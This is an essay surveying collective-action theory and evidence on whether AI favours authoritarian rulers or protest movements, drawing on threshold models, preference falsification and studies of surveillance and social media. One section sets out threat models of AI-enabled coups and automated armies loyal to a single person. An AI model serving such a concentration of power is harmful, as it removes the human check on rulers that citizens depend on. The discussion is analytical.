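# Collective action and coordination under AI: does it help rulers or challengers more?

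## Why rebels and rulers both struggle to act together

Collective action means many people combining their efforts for something they all want, such as higher wages, a cleaner river or a different government. Authoritarian rulers and their challengers both depend on it. Challengers, the citizens and organizations trying to remove the ruler or force a concession from him, need large numbers of people to march, strike or refuse orders at about the same time. The ruler needs ministers, police officers, soldiers and tax collectors to keep following his orders. Both sides have to find, reach, persuade, check on and trust people, which takes money and time and involves risk.

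Artificial intelligence (AI) may reduce the number of people needed for much of that work. Software can now read and write messages, recognize faces and look for patterns in the behavior of millions of people, which used to take a large staff. Whether this helps rulers or challengers more is still an open question, and the answer depends partly on why acting together is hard. Social scientists have found two obstacles. People have a reason to leave the effort and danger to others, and even those willing to act may hold back because they doubt that enough others will.

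### Olson's argument

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that large groups of people with a common interest usually will not act on it, even if all the members are rational and agree on the goal.

Olson's reason lies in the kind of benefit that groups pursue. He defines a public good as one that nobody in a group can feasibly be kept from enjoying once anyone in the group enjoys it. A tariff reaches every producer in the industry, and the fall of a dictator reaches every citizen. Someone who helps to bring about such a benefit bears the whole burden of his own help, but he would receive the benefit anyway if others did the work, so only the burden affects his decision. Economists call it free riding when people leave others to provide a shared benefit that they will enjoy anyway. Olson's best evidence was the state. Citizens value law and order, and patriotism is a strong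 feeling, yet no major state in modern history had managed to support itself on voluntary contributions instead of taxes.

Olson argued that people may stay home even when they foresee that everyone will lose if everyone does. He compared them to firms in a competitive market. Every firm knows that the price will fall if all firms expand production, but each expands anyway because no competitor would notice its restraint. Likewise, nobody in a large organization notices one missing dues payer, so his choice doesn't affect whether others stay.

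Olson allowed two exceptions, one of which is the small group. A single member may gain so much from the shared benefit that he would provide all of it himself, and in a somewhat larger group the members can at least see who is shirking and respond. This depends on whether others notice a person's contribution, and group size is only a rough guide to that. In a footnote Olson added that noticeability depends on what members know, so a group that publicizes each member's conduct can expose contributions that would otherwise go unnoticed. He doubted that groups could do much to raise noticeability beyond improving information, which is something AI is good at.

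The other exception is the selective incentive, a reward or punishment that a person receives only because of what they did. Examples include prison for tax evaders and benefits that a union gives only to its members. Olson thought large groups could not act without such incentives, and he applied this to revolution. A worker who would gain from a workers' government still has no reason to risk his life for it, since he would benefit from its policies whether or not he had fought. So it seemed natural to Olson that small, disciplined conspiracies had carried out the Marxist revolutions when governments were weak.

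### The arithmetic of joining a revolt

The economist Gordon Tullock turned this reasoning into a comparison of payoffs. Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, gave the puzzle its name, and Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024), in *Revolutions and rational choice*, set out a simplified version of his framework. Let V be what the success of the revolt is worth to one person, and C the cost he expects from joining, including the risk of injury and punishment. He faces three possible situations:

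- The revolt wins comfortably whether or not he joins (probability p₁).
- The two sides are so nearly equal that his joining decides the outcome (probability p₂).
- The revolt loses whatever he does (probability p₃).

If he joins, he can expect (p₁ + p₂)V − C. If he stays home, he can expect p₁V. Subtracting the second quantity from the first leaves

p₂V − C.

The term p₁V cancels because he gets that part of the benefit either way. The public benefit now affects his choice only through the small chance that he is decisive.

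Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 50,000 dollars to a person and that his joining raises its chance by one in a million. The public benefit then gives him a motive to join worth five cents (50,000 × 0.000001 = 0.05). Suppose also that joining carries a one in ten thousand risk of a punishment he would pay 50,000 dollars to avoid. The expected cost is five dollars, a hundred times the motive. If he hated the government more and so valued success twice as much, the motive would rise to ten cents. Success would have to be worth five million dollars to him for the public benefit alone to cover the cost. A private payment of five dollars for joining, or a five-dollar fine for staying away, would also cover it.

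One implication is that misery alone should predict very little about revolt. Apolte (2015), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, regards this as the part of Tullock's work that holds up best: reasoning strictly from individual choices cannot establish a link between how deprived a population is and how likely it is to overthrow its government. Some historical support comes from David Snyder and Charles Tilly's study of France, which found no correlation between mass hardship and collective violence from 1830 to 1960.

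Yet revolutions with enormous participation do happen, and selective incentives can explain some of that participation. Samuel Popkin's study of Vietnam, which Courtois and colleagues summarize, describes how religious movements and the communist-led Viet Minh won over peasants by representing them in court against landlords, dealing with officials for them, and getting rents lowered. Only people who joined received this help. Popkin also compared two famines in the same central provinces. Around 1900, some thirty thousand people died without any widespread protest, while in 1930 and 1931, during a less severe famine, the peasants revolted. By then more than three hundred Communists were at work there, and Popkin attributed the difference to organization, above all communication and coordination.

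This explanation doesn't account for why anyone would build the organization in the first place. The founders carried the heaviest risks before it had any favors to hand out, with nobody to reward them. Courtois and colleagues call this the first-mover paradox. Some founders surely hope for prestige and high office. But Lenin told a Swiss audience in January 1917 that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the revolution, which suggests he wasn't working for a government post.

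In other cases it is hard to find selective incentives at all. Saxonberg (1999) points out in *The 'Velvet Revolution' and the Limits of Rational Choice Models* that when Czechoslovaks demonstrated against communist rule in 1989, they did so after working hours, and few marched from their workplaces in organized groups. Rewarding or punishing people for their conduct requires someone who can observe it, but the organizers could not monitor who came, and neighbors could not identify the free riders and punish them.

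Another way out is to drop the assumption that people care only about themselves. Shadmehr's *Protest Puzzles* uses a global game, a type of model in which each player has a slightly different, noisy view of the situation. In this model, a person on the edge of joining has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being decisive, where N is the number of other citizens, so the chance shrinks as the country grows. But if he values success at b₀ + b₁N, where b₀ is his own gain and b₁ is the value he puts on each fellow citizen's gain, then the chance multiplied by that value approaches b₁ as the country grows, rather than zero. With a million other citizens, a person who would gain 50,000 dollars himself and values each other citizen's gain at five dollars would accept a cost of about 5.05 dollars. Without that concern for others, he would accept five cents. So even a slight concern for strangers can motivate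 a person more than his own stake does, which may be why revolutionary rhetoric dwells on other people. Shadmehr quotes a 1777 sermon in which Abraham Keteltas told the American rebels that they contended for "the happiness of millions yet unborn".

### Free riding and coordination

Some people would gladly join a protest of a hundred thousand but never one of fifty. They face a coordination problem, since each would act if confident that enough others would too. Dennis Chong described the American civil rights movement in these terms. According to the summary of his work in *Rational Revolutions* (Wintrobe 2003), people gain something from having taken part in a successful movement, beyond what it wins for everyone, so joining becomes more attractive as numbers grow. A leader then has less need to bribe people, but has to convince them that others will join.

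Learning that turnout will be high gives people in a coordination problem a reason to go, but it gives free riders a reason to stay home, since the others will manage without them. Game theorists call actions strategic complements when others' participation makes one's own more attractive, and strategic substitutes when it makes one's own less attractive. Most formal models of protest assume complements. But when Davide Cantoni and colleagues ran an experiment with potential participants in Hong Kong's democracy movement, those who were told that others were more likely to protest became less likely to protest themselves.

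Shadmehr reconciles the two by considering when one more person matters. Suppose a protest succeeds if a fraction q of the population joins, and each of the others joins with probability p. One more person is most likely to tip the result when p equals q. If someone expects 20 percent to join, news of further support makes him feel superfluous when the protest needs only 10 percent, but makes him feel that his presence could count when it needs 60. Modest aims, such as voicing anger about corruption, therefore tend to produce free riding, while an attempt to bring down a strong government tends to produce a coordination problem. Under some conditions, a weaker government may even be safer, because everybody assumes that others will bring it down.

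AI tools can affect coordination and free riding differently. An app that reliably showed people how many others intended to march would ease the coordination problem, at least if the figure became common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on), a condition the game theorist Michael Chwe has studied closely. The app would not reduce free riding, and for a modest demand it might increase it. A face-recognition system that records who attended affects free riding by letting someone reward or punish individuals, but it leaves each of them about as unsure of the turnout as before.

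### Thresholds and cascades

Whether a person joins a collective action can depend heavily on what he expects others to do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must be acting before he joins in, which is the point at which the benefits he sees in joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks he sees. Someone with a threshold of zero will start a riot alone, while a cautious person with much to lose may have a threshold of 80 or 90 percent.

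Granovetter imagined a hundred people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

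The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and F(x) the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

If 60 percent have joined, the share in the next round is the share of people whose thresholds are 60 percent or less. The process stops when these two shares are equal, or F(r) = r. The group's average opinion can therefore be a poor guide to what the group does. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give an extreme case in which everyone has a threshold of one, meaning each person will act once one other person has. All are eager to act, but no one will go first.

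In Granovetter's model, people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko also ran simulations in which people sometimes joined too early or failed to join when they should have, with an average error rate of about 3 percent in one version, and most of the unpredictability disappeared. A few people who join by accident can carry a cascade across a gap in the thresholds, and can even start one in a group that has no natural instigator. Real people are surely at least that erratic, so the fate of a real uprising probably does not depend on one person. A crowd's behavior still depends on how willingness varies among its members and on what they can see of one another.

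### Why revolutions surprise everyone

Granovetter took thresholds as given. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, proposed a political explanation of where they come from. In his model, each person has a private preference, which he would express in a secret ballot, and a public preference, which he conveys to others. Preference falsification occurs when social or political pressure leads someone to express a public preference that differs from his private one.

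Two things bear on what a person says in public. One is reputation, meaning the rewards and penalties that come from being known to stand on one side or the other, and each side can offer more of the rewards as its public following grows. The other is integrity, the discomfort of misrepresenting oneself, which increases with the distance between what one says and what one thinks. Let x be a person's private preference, running from 0 (wholly for the government) to 1 (wholly for the opposition), and S the share of the public he expects to side openly with the opposition. Then

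- siding with the government is worth f(1 − S) + N(1 − x);
- siding with the opposition is worth F(S) + N(x).

Here f and F stand for the reputational rewards on each side, and N stands for integrity. The person chooses the side with the larger payoff. Neither formula includes the value of changing the government. Kuran left it out because, as Olson argued, one person's effect on the outcome is negligible. The citizens in Kuran's model change sides only for personal reasons.

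A government can therefore be widely hated and still be stable. In one of Kuran's examples, open opposition starts at zero. If people expect it to be below 50 percent, anyone who has spoken up falls silent again and it returns to zero. If they expect more than 50 percent, it climbs to 80 percent. A small change in incentives, such as foreign money that helps the opposition look after its supporters, lowers the tipping point to 20 percent, and beyond that point everyone now joins the opposition. The society is much closer to revolution than before, but an observer would see no difference because open opposition is still zero.

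Kuran thought this was why the great revolutions surprised even well-informed people. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy ended, a CIA study described the Shah's position as very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Afterwards the same events look inevitable, because people stop hiding their grievances and historians can easily find enough of them to construct a cause.

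Eastern Europe supplied another case within months of that article. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran argued that East Europeans had hidden their dislike of communist rule so thoroughly that they misled everyone, themselves included, about the chances of an uprising, and made the governments they despised look invincible. Opposition could then grow explosively once enough people lost their fear of showing it. Susanne Lohmann gave a related account of the Leipzig demonstrations, in which turnout showed others how widespread discontent was. The authorities seem to have understood the value of keeping people from learning what others thought. The Czechoslovak government conducted opinion polls, but every issue of its polling bulletin reminded researchers not to show it even to friends. Kuran concluded that political revolutions would keep surprising the world.

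Whether an uprising spreads may depend more on what people can see of one another than on the courage of the first few. Lustick and Miodownik (2019), in *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?*, built a computer simulation of Kuran's theory and varied how much each citizen knew about the rest of the population. The knowledge of the early followers, who move just after the first dissidents, affected whether a cascade occurred considerably more than the first movers did. A simulation cannot establish that real uprisings work this way, but if they do, software that controls what moderately discontented people see matters more than software that emboldens the first dissidents.

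### What threshold models leave out

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, many commentators used cascade models to explain what social media had done. The writer Tom Slee thought they relied on these models too heavily. In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012), which he called amateur rumination, he objected that a model of individuals connected in a network emphasizes connectivity and the flow of information, and treats organizations, shared identity and the difficulty of establishing trust as marginal. These are marginal because they are hard to express in such a model, and nothing in the evidence requires treating them that way.

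He also complained that researchers can diagnose preference falsification only after an uprising, since beforehand a nation of people hiding their views looks just like a contented one. This seems too strong. Kuran drew on surveys from before 1989, including a 1983 report on how people in five communist countries would have voted if they could, so private opinion was at least partly measurable. His other complaint, that cascade models usually assume safety in numbers, is harder to answer. Tiananmen Square did not become safer as it filled. A government that can ignore a small gathering may feel it has to crush a large one.

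Specialists have found similar gaps. Apolte notes that threshold models can explain a sudden mass protest but not why the ruler then leaves, which also requires a change in the loyalty of the people around him. Wintrobe complains that research on protest and repression ignores the strength of the state. The same crackdown may deter people who think the government is strong and provoke people who think it is failing. The individuals in a simple threshold model only react, so Granovetter's model has no organizers like Popkin's three hundred Communists. Real organizers choose a date and a demand with the government's likely response in mind, and governments choose whom to arrest first.

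Threshold models are still the best account available of how mass protests can break out in a quiet country within weeks. They are much weaker at explaining how protests lead to a change of government, which depends largely on what the ruler's side does.

### The ruler's version of the problem

Olson's theory implies that a ruler starts with advantages. He already has an organization, so someone else has dealt with the first-mover paradox. He can routinely use selective incentives such as pay, promotion, taxes and prison. The ruling circle he most depends on, made up of ministers, generals, party leaders and security chiefs, is small, and each member has a great deal at stake. Olson expected groups like this to be able to act together.

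They can also act against him. Apolte presents Tullock as arguing that the danger to a dictator almost always comes from the circle around him rather than the broad public. If a general's support would raise a plot's chance of success by ten percentage points, and success would bring him an office worth five million dollars to him, his incentive to join is worth 500,000 dollars, compared with five cents for the ordinary citizen in the earlier example. This is why dictators worry about coups even when the public isn't protesting.

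Conspirators also have a coordination problem. Even the most powerful official has power only because other officials do as he asks, and he cannot safely ask whether they would join a plot. Apolte models this the way others model crowds. Each member of a group estimates what share of the group is disloyal. Disloyalty becomes safer and spreads above a critical share, and dies out below it, so the ruler needs to keep the estimate low. A demonstrator may get satisfaction from taking part whatever the result, but a plotter typically gets his reward only if the plot succeeds. For a reward of the same size, the plotter therefore needs to expect more people to join him before he acts. However, the rewards of a palace plot are usually larger, which makes him willing to act with fewer.

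The same reasoning applies further down the ranks. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd faces severe punishment if he alone refuses but probably very little if his whole unit does, so his choice depends on what he expects the others to do. For a related reason, Kuran's model gives people different weights, with a lieutenant stationed in the capital counting for more than a peasant in a remote region. A few defections by well-placed people can achieve what a very large march cannot. Kuran also cites Tullock's observation that horrendously inefficient governments, such as those of Albania and North Korea, tend to last as long as their elites stay united.

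But unity also slows a government down, because it can act only when its members agree. As the demonstrations grew in 1978, the Shah jailed some of his former ministers and abolished the Women's Ministry to placate the opposition. Anything more drastic would have required his family, his generals and his ministers to agree on a new course within weeks, and Kuran doubts that any leadership can do that.

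A ruler also faces what Wintrobe calls the dictator's dilemma. Repression makes people afraid to show displeasure, so the more he relies on it, the less he can tell how much support he has, either in the country or among those with the power to depose him. Preference falsification hides citizens' real views from him as well as from one another. Wintrobe's rulers respond by buying loyalty as well as enforcing obedience, and they overpay because they cannot see exactly whose loyalty is for sale.

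### The costs that AI might lower

Olson's costs of organization include communication between members, bargaining over who does what, and creating, staffing and maintaining any formal body. Monitoring and selective incentives also belong on the list because members may free ride, as does trust, because some may be informers or feign loyalty. The last column of the table is inferred from what current software can do, and we need evidence to judge how far the effect is real, and for whom.

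| Cost | For challengers | For the ruler | What AI might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding people | Locating sympathizers who hide their views | Locating opponents, and officials who are wavering | Infer opinions from posts, contacts and movements |
| Communicating | Agreeing on a demand, a date and a place | Getting the same orders and the same story to every office | Write, translate and tailor messages at little cost |
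| Monitoring | Learning who came and who kept a promise | Learning who protested and which officers obeyed | Recognize faces and read through records |
| Rewarding and punishing | Reserving help, status or protection for those who take part | Tying pay, promotion and penalties to conduct | Keep an account of each person's behavior and act on it |
| Building trust | Making sure that a new member is not an informer | Telling real loyalty from a show of it | Check identities and stories, or fabricate them |

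Even equal savings on these items would affect rulers and challengers differently. Olson stressed that a group must meet a minimum cost of organization before it obtains anything. The ruler met that cost long ago and challengers often have not, so cheaper organizing could matter most to a movement that does not yet exist. However, the ruler's running costs are far larger. If software halves the expense of watching and paying people, he saves more in total and can use the money to buy loyalty or watch people more closely.

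AI may not make it easier for either rebels or rulers to know whom to trust. Software that helps a movement check a newcomer's story can also help an informer invent a more convincing one. Similarly, an official who knows that AI scans his messages for signs of disloyalty has good reason to use AI to make them sound loyal.

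## The case that AI helps rulers more

Those who think AI helps rulers more argue that a ruler already has an organization, including police to operate a new surveillance tool, a budget to pay for it and records to feed into it. They also argue that software can now do work that rulers have always needed large numbers of people to do.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known proponent of this view. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argues that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. "AI-enabled autocracies would not have such limits," he writes, and citizens might find them extremely hard to overthrow. He is describing AI well beyond today's, which he pictures as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

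### How the advantage would work

Rulers are already organized, so they can put a new tool to use within months. Amodei also doubts that citizens could catch up. Drones can counter drones, and people may learn to resist propaganda, but he thinks such defenses will work only with AI about as powerful as the attacker's. Rival governments might have such AI, but he says a ruler's own population would not. This assumes that citizens cannot buy or borrow systems close to the government's best, which is probably true in some countries and false in others.

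Suppose one officer can keep up with the messages of a hundred people. A country of 50 million adults would need half a million officers just to read, and someone would have to make sure they were not lazy, corrupt or sympathetic to what they read. AI could help with both problems. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) write in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that state surveillance is older than AI but that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labor of maintaining it. Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, raised the second problem in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, an interview with the China scholar Rory Truex. A government that gets its information from a machine depends less on human watchers who have aims of their own.

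Amodei expects that an AI reading billions of conversations could list the people who disagree with the government, even those who had never said so, and could "detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out before they grow". If that worked, preference falsification would hide citizens' opinions only from one another, and the ruler would escape much of the dictator's dilemma.

A ruler may also need to stop a movement at only one step. Suppose a protest movement has to find sympathizers, reach them, agree on a date, assemble, and hold together when the police respond. If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole attempt succeeds about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). If AI then helps the challengers raise four of the steps to 90 percent but helps the ruler cut the fifth to 20 percent, the chance of success falls to about 13 percent (0.9⁴ × 0.2).

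This calculation overstates the ruler's advantage, because movements can often find a way around a blocked step, and they can try again. Ten independent attempts at 13 percent each give a chance of about 75 percent that at least one succeeds. So the argument depends on whether a failed attempt leaves the challengers weaker. Surveillance makes that more likely, because the police can use the first protest to identify the people who would organize the second. However, software that picks out organizers will make mistakes.

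The last step is obedience. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd if they expect their comrades to refuse, but an armed drone would not refuse because others did. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that trained humans are more likely than an automated drone army to object to unlawful orders. His main fear about such weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". *AI-Enabled Coups*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, extends the point to government offices. It argues that leaders have always needed a workforce's cooperation, which spreads power through society, and that AI systems loyal to a single person would remove that need.

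Automation might also make a regime last longer. Human supporters grow old, quarrel and change their minds, but a ruler could in principle keep restoring the same saved copy of an AI system that had obeyed him. Some people who think AI helps rulers more therefore worry that dictatorship could become permanent, not just stronger.

### Where its proponents disagree

They disagree about who poses the greatest threat. Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first, because it combines advanced AI with autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI come second. They have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence agencies on their own citizens, but AI tools that need very few operators could bypass those safeguards. He ranks undemocratic countries with large datacenters third and AI companies fourth, which he admits is awkward to say as the head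 of one. He concludes that the United States should not sell advanced chips to China, a policy that would also hold back his company's Chinese competitors.

Forethought considers the risk that a small group, possibly centered on a head of state, uses AI to seize power. On this account, AI helps whoever controls the systems, who may not be the current ruler. An official who gained control of an automated army could remove the ruler and then be harder to remove himself.

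Sania and colleagues doubt that the problem is limited to autocracies. They compared six systems across ten stages, from the first idea to current use. The systems included the license plate readers that Flock Safety supplies in the United States, the facial recognition vans of the British police, and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police data system. They found the same features that make repression easier in both democracies and autocracies, though in different mixtures, where they had expected large differences. These features were police use of administrative data, gaps in regulation, operators who bypass human oversight, and data fields that identify vulnerable groups.

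Sania and colleagues also found that a system can be dangerous without being centralized, because nobody is accountable for the whole when many agencies and companies each run a part. Amodei, by contrast, pictures one man commanding a drone army. The study covered only systems with enough public documentation to examine, so its sample cannot show how common such features are. It also looked at how the systems were built and used rather than whether protest declined.

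Truex holds the view less firmly. He had worried that the Chinese government had "invented its way out of the problem of revolution". His guests, Roberts and Jennifer Pan, think a new technology does not favor either side in advance, and he said their answers had cheered him up a little.

Perhaps the most important difference is that Amodei's argument is mostly about future AI that could detect a whole population's loyalties and run an army, while the systems in Sania and colleagues' comparison are already in use. Only systems already in use can have left any evidence so far.

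### What Chinese police bought and what happened next

The main quantitative evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether facial recognition helps the government control unrest, and whether government purchases in turn help the industry. It combines 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports, with 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. It identifies 28,023 contracts that public security agencies awarded to facial recognition firms. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

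Police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of new hires worked at desks rather than on patrol. In this case at least, the ruler's side adopted AI quickly and seems to have saved labor with it.

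It is harder to tell whether the AI then reduced unrest. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so places with a lot of AI could have more unrest than others even if the AI works. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this. Weather can make a protest more or less likely on a given day, and the police have no influence over it. From 18 weather measures, a statistical procedure selected the combinations that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The researchers then compared how much unrest the same kind of weather produced in prefectures with more and less AI. In simplified form, they estimated

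unrest = a × weather + b × AI + c × (weather × AI) + other factors.

"Weather" is how favorable the weather is to unrest, and "AI" is the total amount of AI that local public security agencies had bought by the previous quarter. The other factors include lasting differences between prefectures and changes that affected the whole country. In the basic version, a is about 0.92 and c is about −0.23, so one standard deviation more AI lowers the effect of favorable weather by a quarter, from 0.92 to 0.69. This reduction applies only to the additional unrest that favorable weather brings, not to all unrest.

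When police had bought both AI and cameras, the reduction was more than half, but cameras alone made no detectable difference. This fits the argument about labor, since footage is of little use to the police until a person or a program can go through it.

The researchers also checked other explanations. AI bought by agencies outside public security, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result probably isn't just a sign of modern, competent local government. Earlier unrest did not change the effect of the weather either. But the estimate is imprecise. With all the economic and population controls, the reduction is about 28 percent, and a rough 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the published standard errors runs from about 2 to 54 percent. The weather is also outside anyone's control, but police choose how much AI to buy, and those that bought a lot may have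 improved in other ways that the researchers could not measure.

The other half of the study is about the firms. Beraja and colleagues call a contract politically motivated if a public security agency signed it in a prefecture that had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years after its first such contract, a firm had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. About half of these were for commercial customers. These firms also became more likely to start exporting, by 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with firms whose first contract came from another part of the government in a prefecture with similarly high unrest. The researchers found no sign that firms without contracts did worse as a result.

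Government data may explain part of this, since a firm that works for the police can train its software on police records. If the pattern is general, a ruler's spending on repression also helps improve the tools for it, and the ruler's early lead could grow. Challengers have no equivalent advantage, because protest movements are rarely large customers.

The study is limited as evidence for the broader case because it covers one technology in one country, whose government cares a great deal about unrest and has the means to act on that concern. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China's stability rests mainly on AI. The protests they could analyze this way are also ones that the weather can encourage or prevent, so they are probably not the most determined. A tool that reduces such protests might do much less against an uprising.

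The event data come from news reports, in a country where the state controls the media. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and that their counts are close to those from Radio Free Asia. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. Still, police who become better at stopping protests may also become better at keeping them out of the news, and the data cannot fully separate the two effects. They have made their data public, but no independent replication seems to have appeared.

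A larger problem for the general argument is that the study measures only the effect of AI used by the state. Chinese protesters in the 2010s had nothing like today's language models. The results are good evidence that an AI tool can help police reduce some kinds of unrest, but they cannot show whether rulers or challengers gain more when both have AI.

### Governments that import the technology

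*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same team, covers 1,636 surveillance AI deals between 2008 and 2021, with buyers in 136 countries. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest. The researchers found no such pattern among mature democracies, or for other advanced technologies from China.

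Mature democracies signed more surveillance AI deals on average than autocracies and weak democracies, 18.2 per country against 8.5. Autocracies and weak democracies stand out only when their deals are compared with their imports of other advanced technologies, such as robotics. The data on these deals come largely from company announcements and press coverage, so secret purchases would be missing.

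In these countries, elections and other institutions tended to deteriorate at about the same time as the purchases. Writing on interest.co.nz, the researchers do not claim that the AI caused this, and treat both the deterioration and the purchases as results of a government seeking more control. They also report suggestive evidence that heavy importers were less likely to become mature democracies later. These findings are fairly good evidence that nervous governments think the technology is worth buying, but much weaker evidence that it keeps them in power.

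### What would have to be true

For AI to help rulers more than challengers overall, most of these claims would have to hold:

- People stay away from protests when they expect the police to identify them, and their fear outweighs any anger that the surveillance causes.
- Rulers can use propaganda and personalized feeds to keep citizens from learning how many others agree with them, and challengers cannot use similar tools to spread that knowledge.
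- Fake crowds damage the challengers' ability to show their numbers more than they damage the ruler's ability to show support.
- Software can identify future unrest early enough, and with few enough false alarms, for the police to stop it.
- AI makes it easier to infiltrate an opposition group than to check who its members are.
- Machines can replace enough soldiers, police and officials that their refusal no longer threatens the ruler, without giving the people who run the machines the power to remove him.
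- The advantages of having more data and computing power keep growing with scale, and challengers cannot get AI good enough to make up for having less.

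## The case that AI helps challengers more

People who think AI helps challengers more also start from the fact that rulers are already organized, but conclude that rulers have less to gain. A government that employs thousands of planners, translators and lawyers can use AI to do much the same work more cheaply, while a dozen students with no staff may be able to do that work for the first time.

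### What a cheap organizer adds

Much of what a movement needs is office work, and chatbots can now help with it. They can help draft and translate demands, plan a route, match volunteers to tasks and tell people what to do if the police stop them. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist who studies civil resistance, suggests some less obvious uses in *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (2025). Chenoweth proposes that AI could map the businesses and officials a ruler depends on, look for weaknesses in a plan before anyone takes a risk, and spot signs of a security breach.

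Help with organizing is more valuable to groups that have not yet reached Olson's minimum cost of organization. Suppose a hundred groups want to start a movement, and the volunteer time available to them is spread evenly from zero to 10,000 hours. If a movement needs 8,000 hours to get going, 20 of them succeed. If AI halves the requirement to 4,000 hours, 60 do. Suppose AI also halves what the police spend on watching each movement. They can then watch 40 movements for what they used to spend on 20, which leaves 20 of the 60 unwatched.

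The result depends on how hard organizing was before AI. If a movement had needed only 5,000 hours, the number would have risen from 50 to 75, and the police could easily have kept up. On this reasoning, AI should help challengers most in countries where hardly anyone could organize before, provided they can get access to it.

A team that needs fewer helpers also runs less risk of including an informer. If each helper has a 2 percent chance of being one, the chance that a team includes at least one is 64 percent with fifty helpers and about 10 percent with five. But if the team uses a chatbot, the company that runs it may be able to read the team's plans. For this reason, Chenoweth wants movements to have independent platforms, but admits that these would take computing power many activists lack.

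Movements without leaders could gain the most. Chenoweth describes how governments have learned to jail a few chosen people instead of attacking a whole crowd. A movement that keeps its schedules, contacts and legal advice in software loses less when the police arrest an organizer. AI might also make bargaining among members easier. Ten thousand people cannot read all of each other's messages, but a program can sort the messages into a few positions and draft a statement of each for the members to vote on, which used to take a committee.

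### What phones and social networks did

Nobody seems to have measured the effect of AI assistants on protest, so the best evidence comes from earlier technologies. Simple comparisons between places are unreliable, because those with many phones or social media users also tend to be richer, younger or more urban. Three teams of economists found ways to address this problem.

One team made use of chance in how VK, Russia's dominant social network, spread. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, and most of its first users had studied at Saint Petersburg State University when he did. Friends and relatives in their home cities joined too, so cities that had sent more students to the university in those years had more VK users in 2011. The number of students a city had sent several years earlier or later did not predict VK use in this way.

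After a fraudulent election in December 2011, protests broke out across Russia. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) used the student numbers to estimate VK's effect in 625 cities. It found that a 10 percent increase in VK users raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 percent. Still, only 0.4 percent of people in cities with protests took part, and a thousand more VK users meant about fifty more protesters.

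Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) later reported, in *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"*, that they had used wrong coordinates for 58 of the cities. The original analysis held constant each city's distance from Moscow and from Saint Petersburg. With the right coordinates, these two distances are almost perfectly correlated, and including both makes the link between student numbers and VK use too weak to support any estimate. The team prefers to use driving distances instead, which gives estimates of 4.3 percentage points and about 18 percent.

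This repair is reasonable, but the size of the effect remains uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on the chance of a protest runs from about 1.6 to 12 percentage points, and a comparison of cities that ignores the student numbers gives only about half a percentage point. The basic pattern does not depend on the repair, because cities that had sent more of Durov's contemporaries still had more protests when both corrected distances were included.

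*Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020) examines how mobile phones affected protest in Africa between 1998 and 2012. Coverage spread more slowly in areas with more lightning, which damages phone equipment. The paper uses this difference in coverage to compare areas of roughly 55 by 55 kilometers within the same country. On average, coverage had no effect on protest. But when national economic growth fell by four percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 percent more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none. The effect was stronger under autocracies and where the government or powerful interests controlled the traditional media.

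Before mobile phones arrived, lightning had no such relationship with protest, which supports the method. The result is less secure when the researchers also let the effects of population, weather and local prosperity vary with economic growth. The estimates remain large, but they remain statistically significant in only one of the three protest databases.

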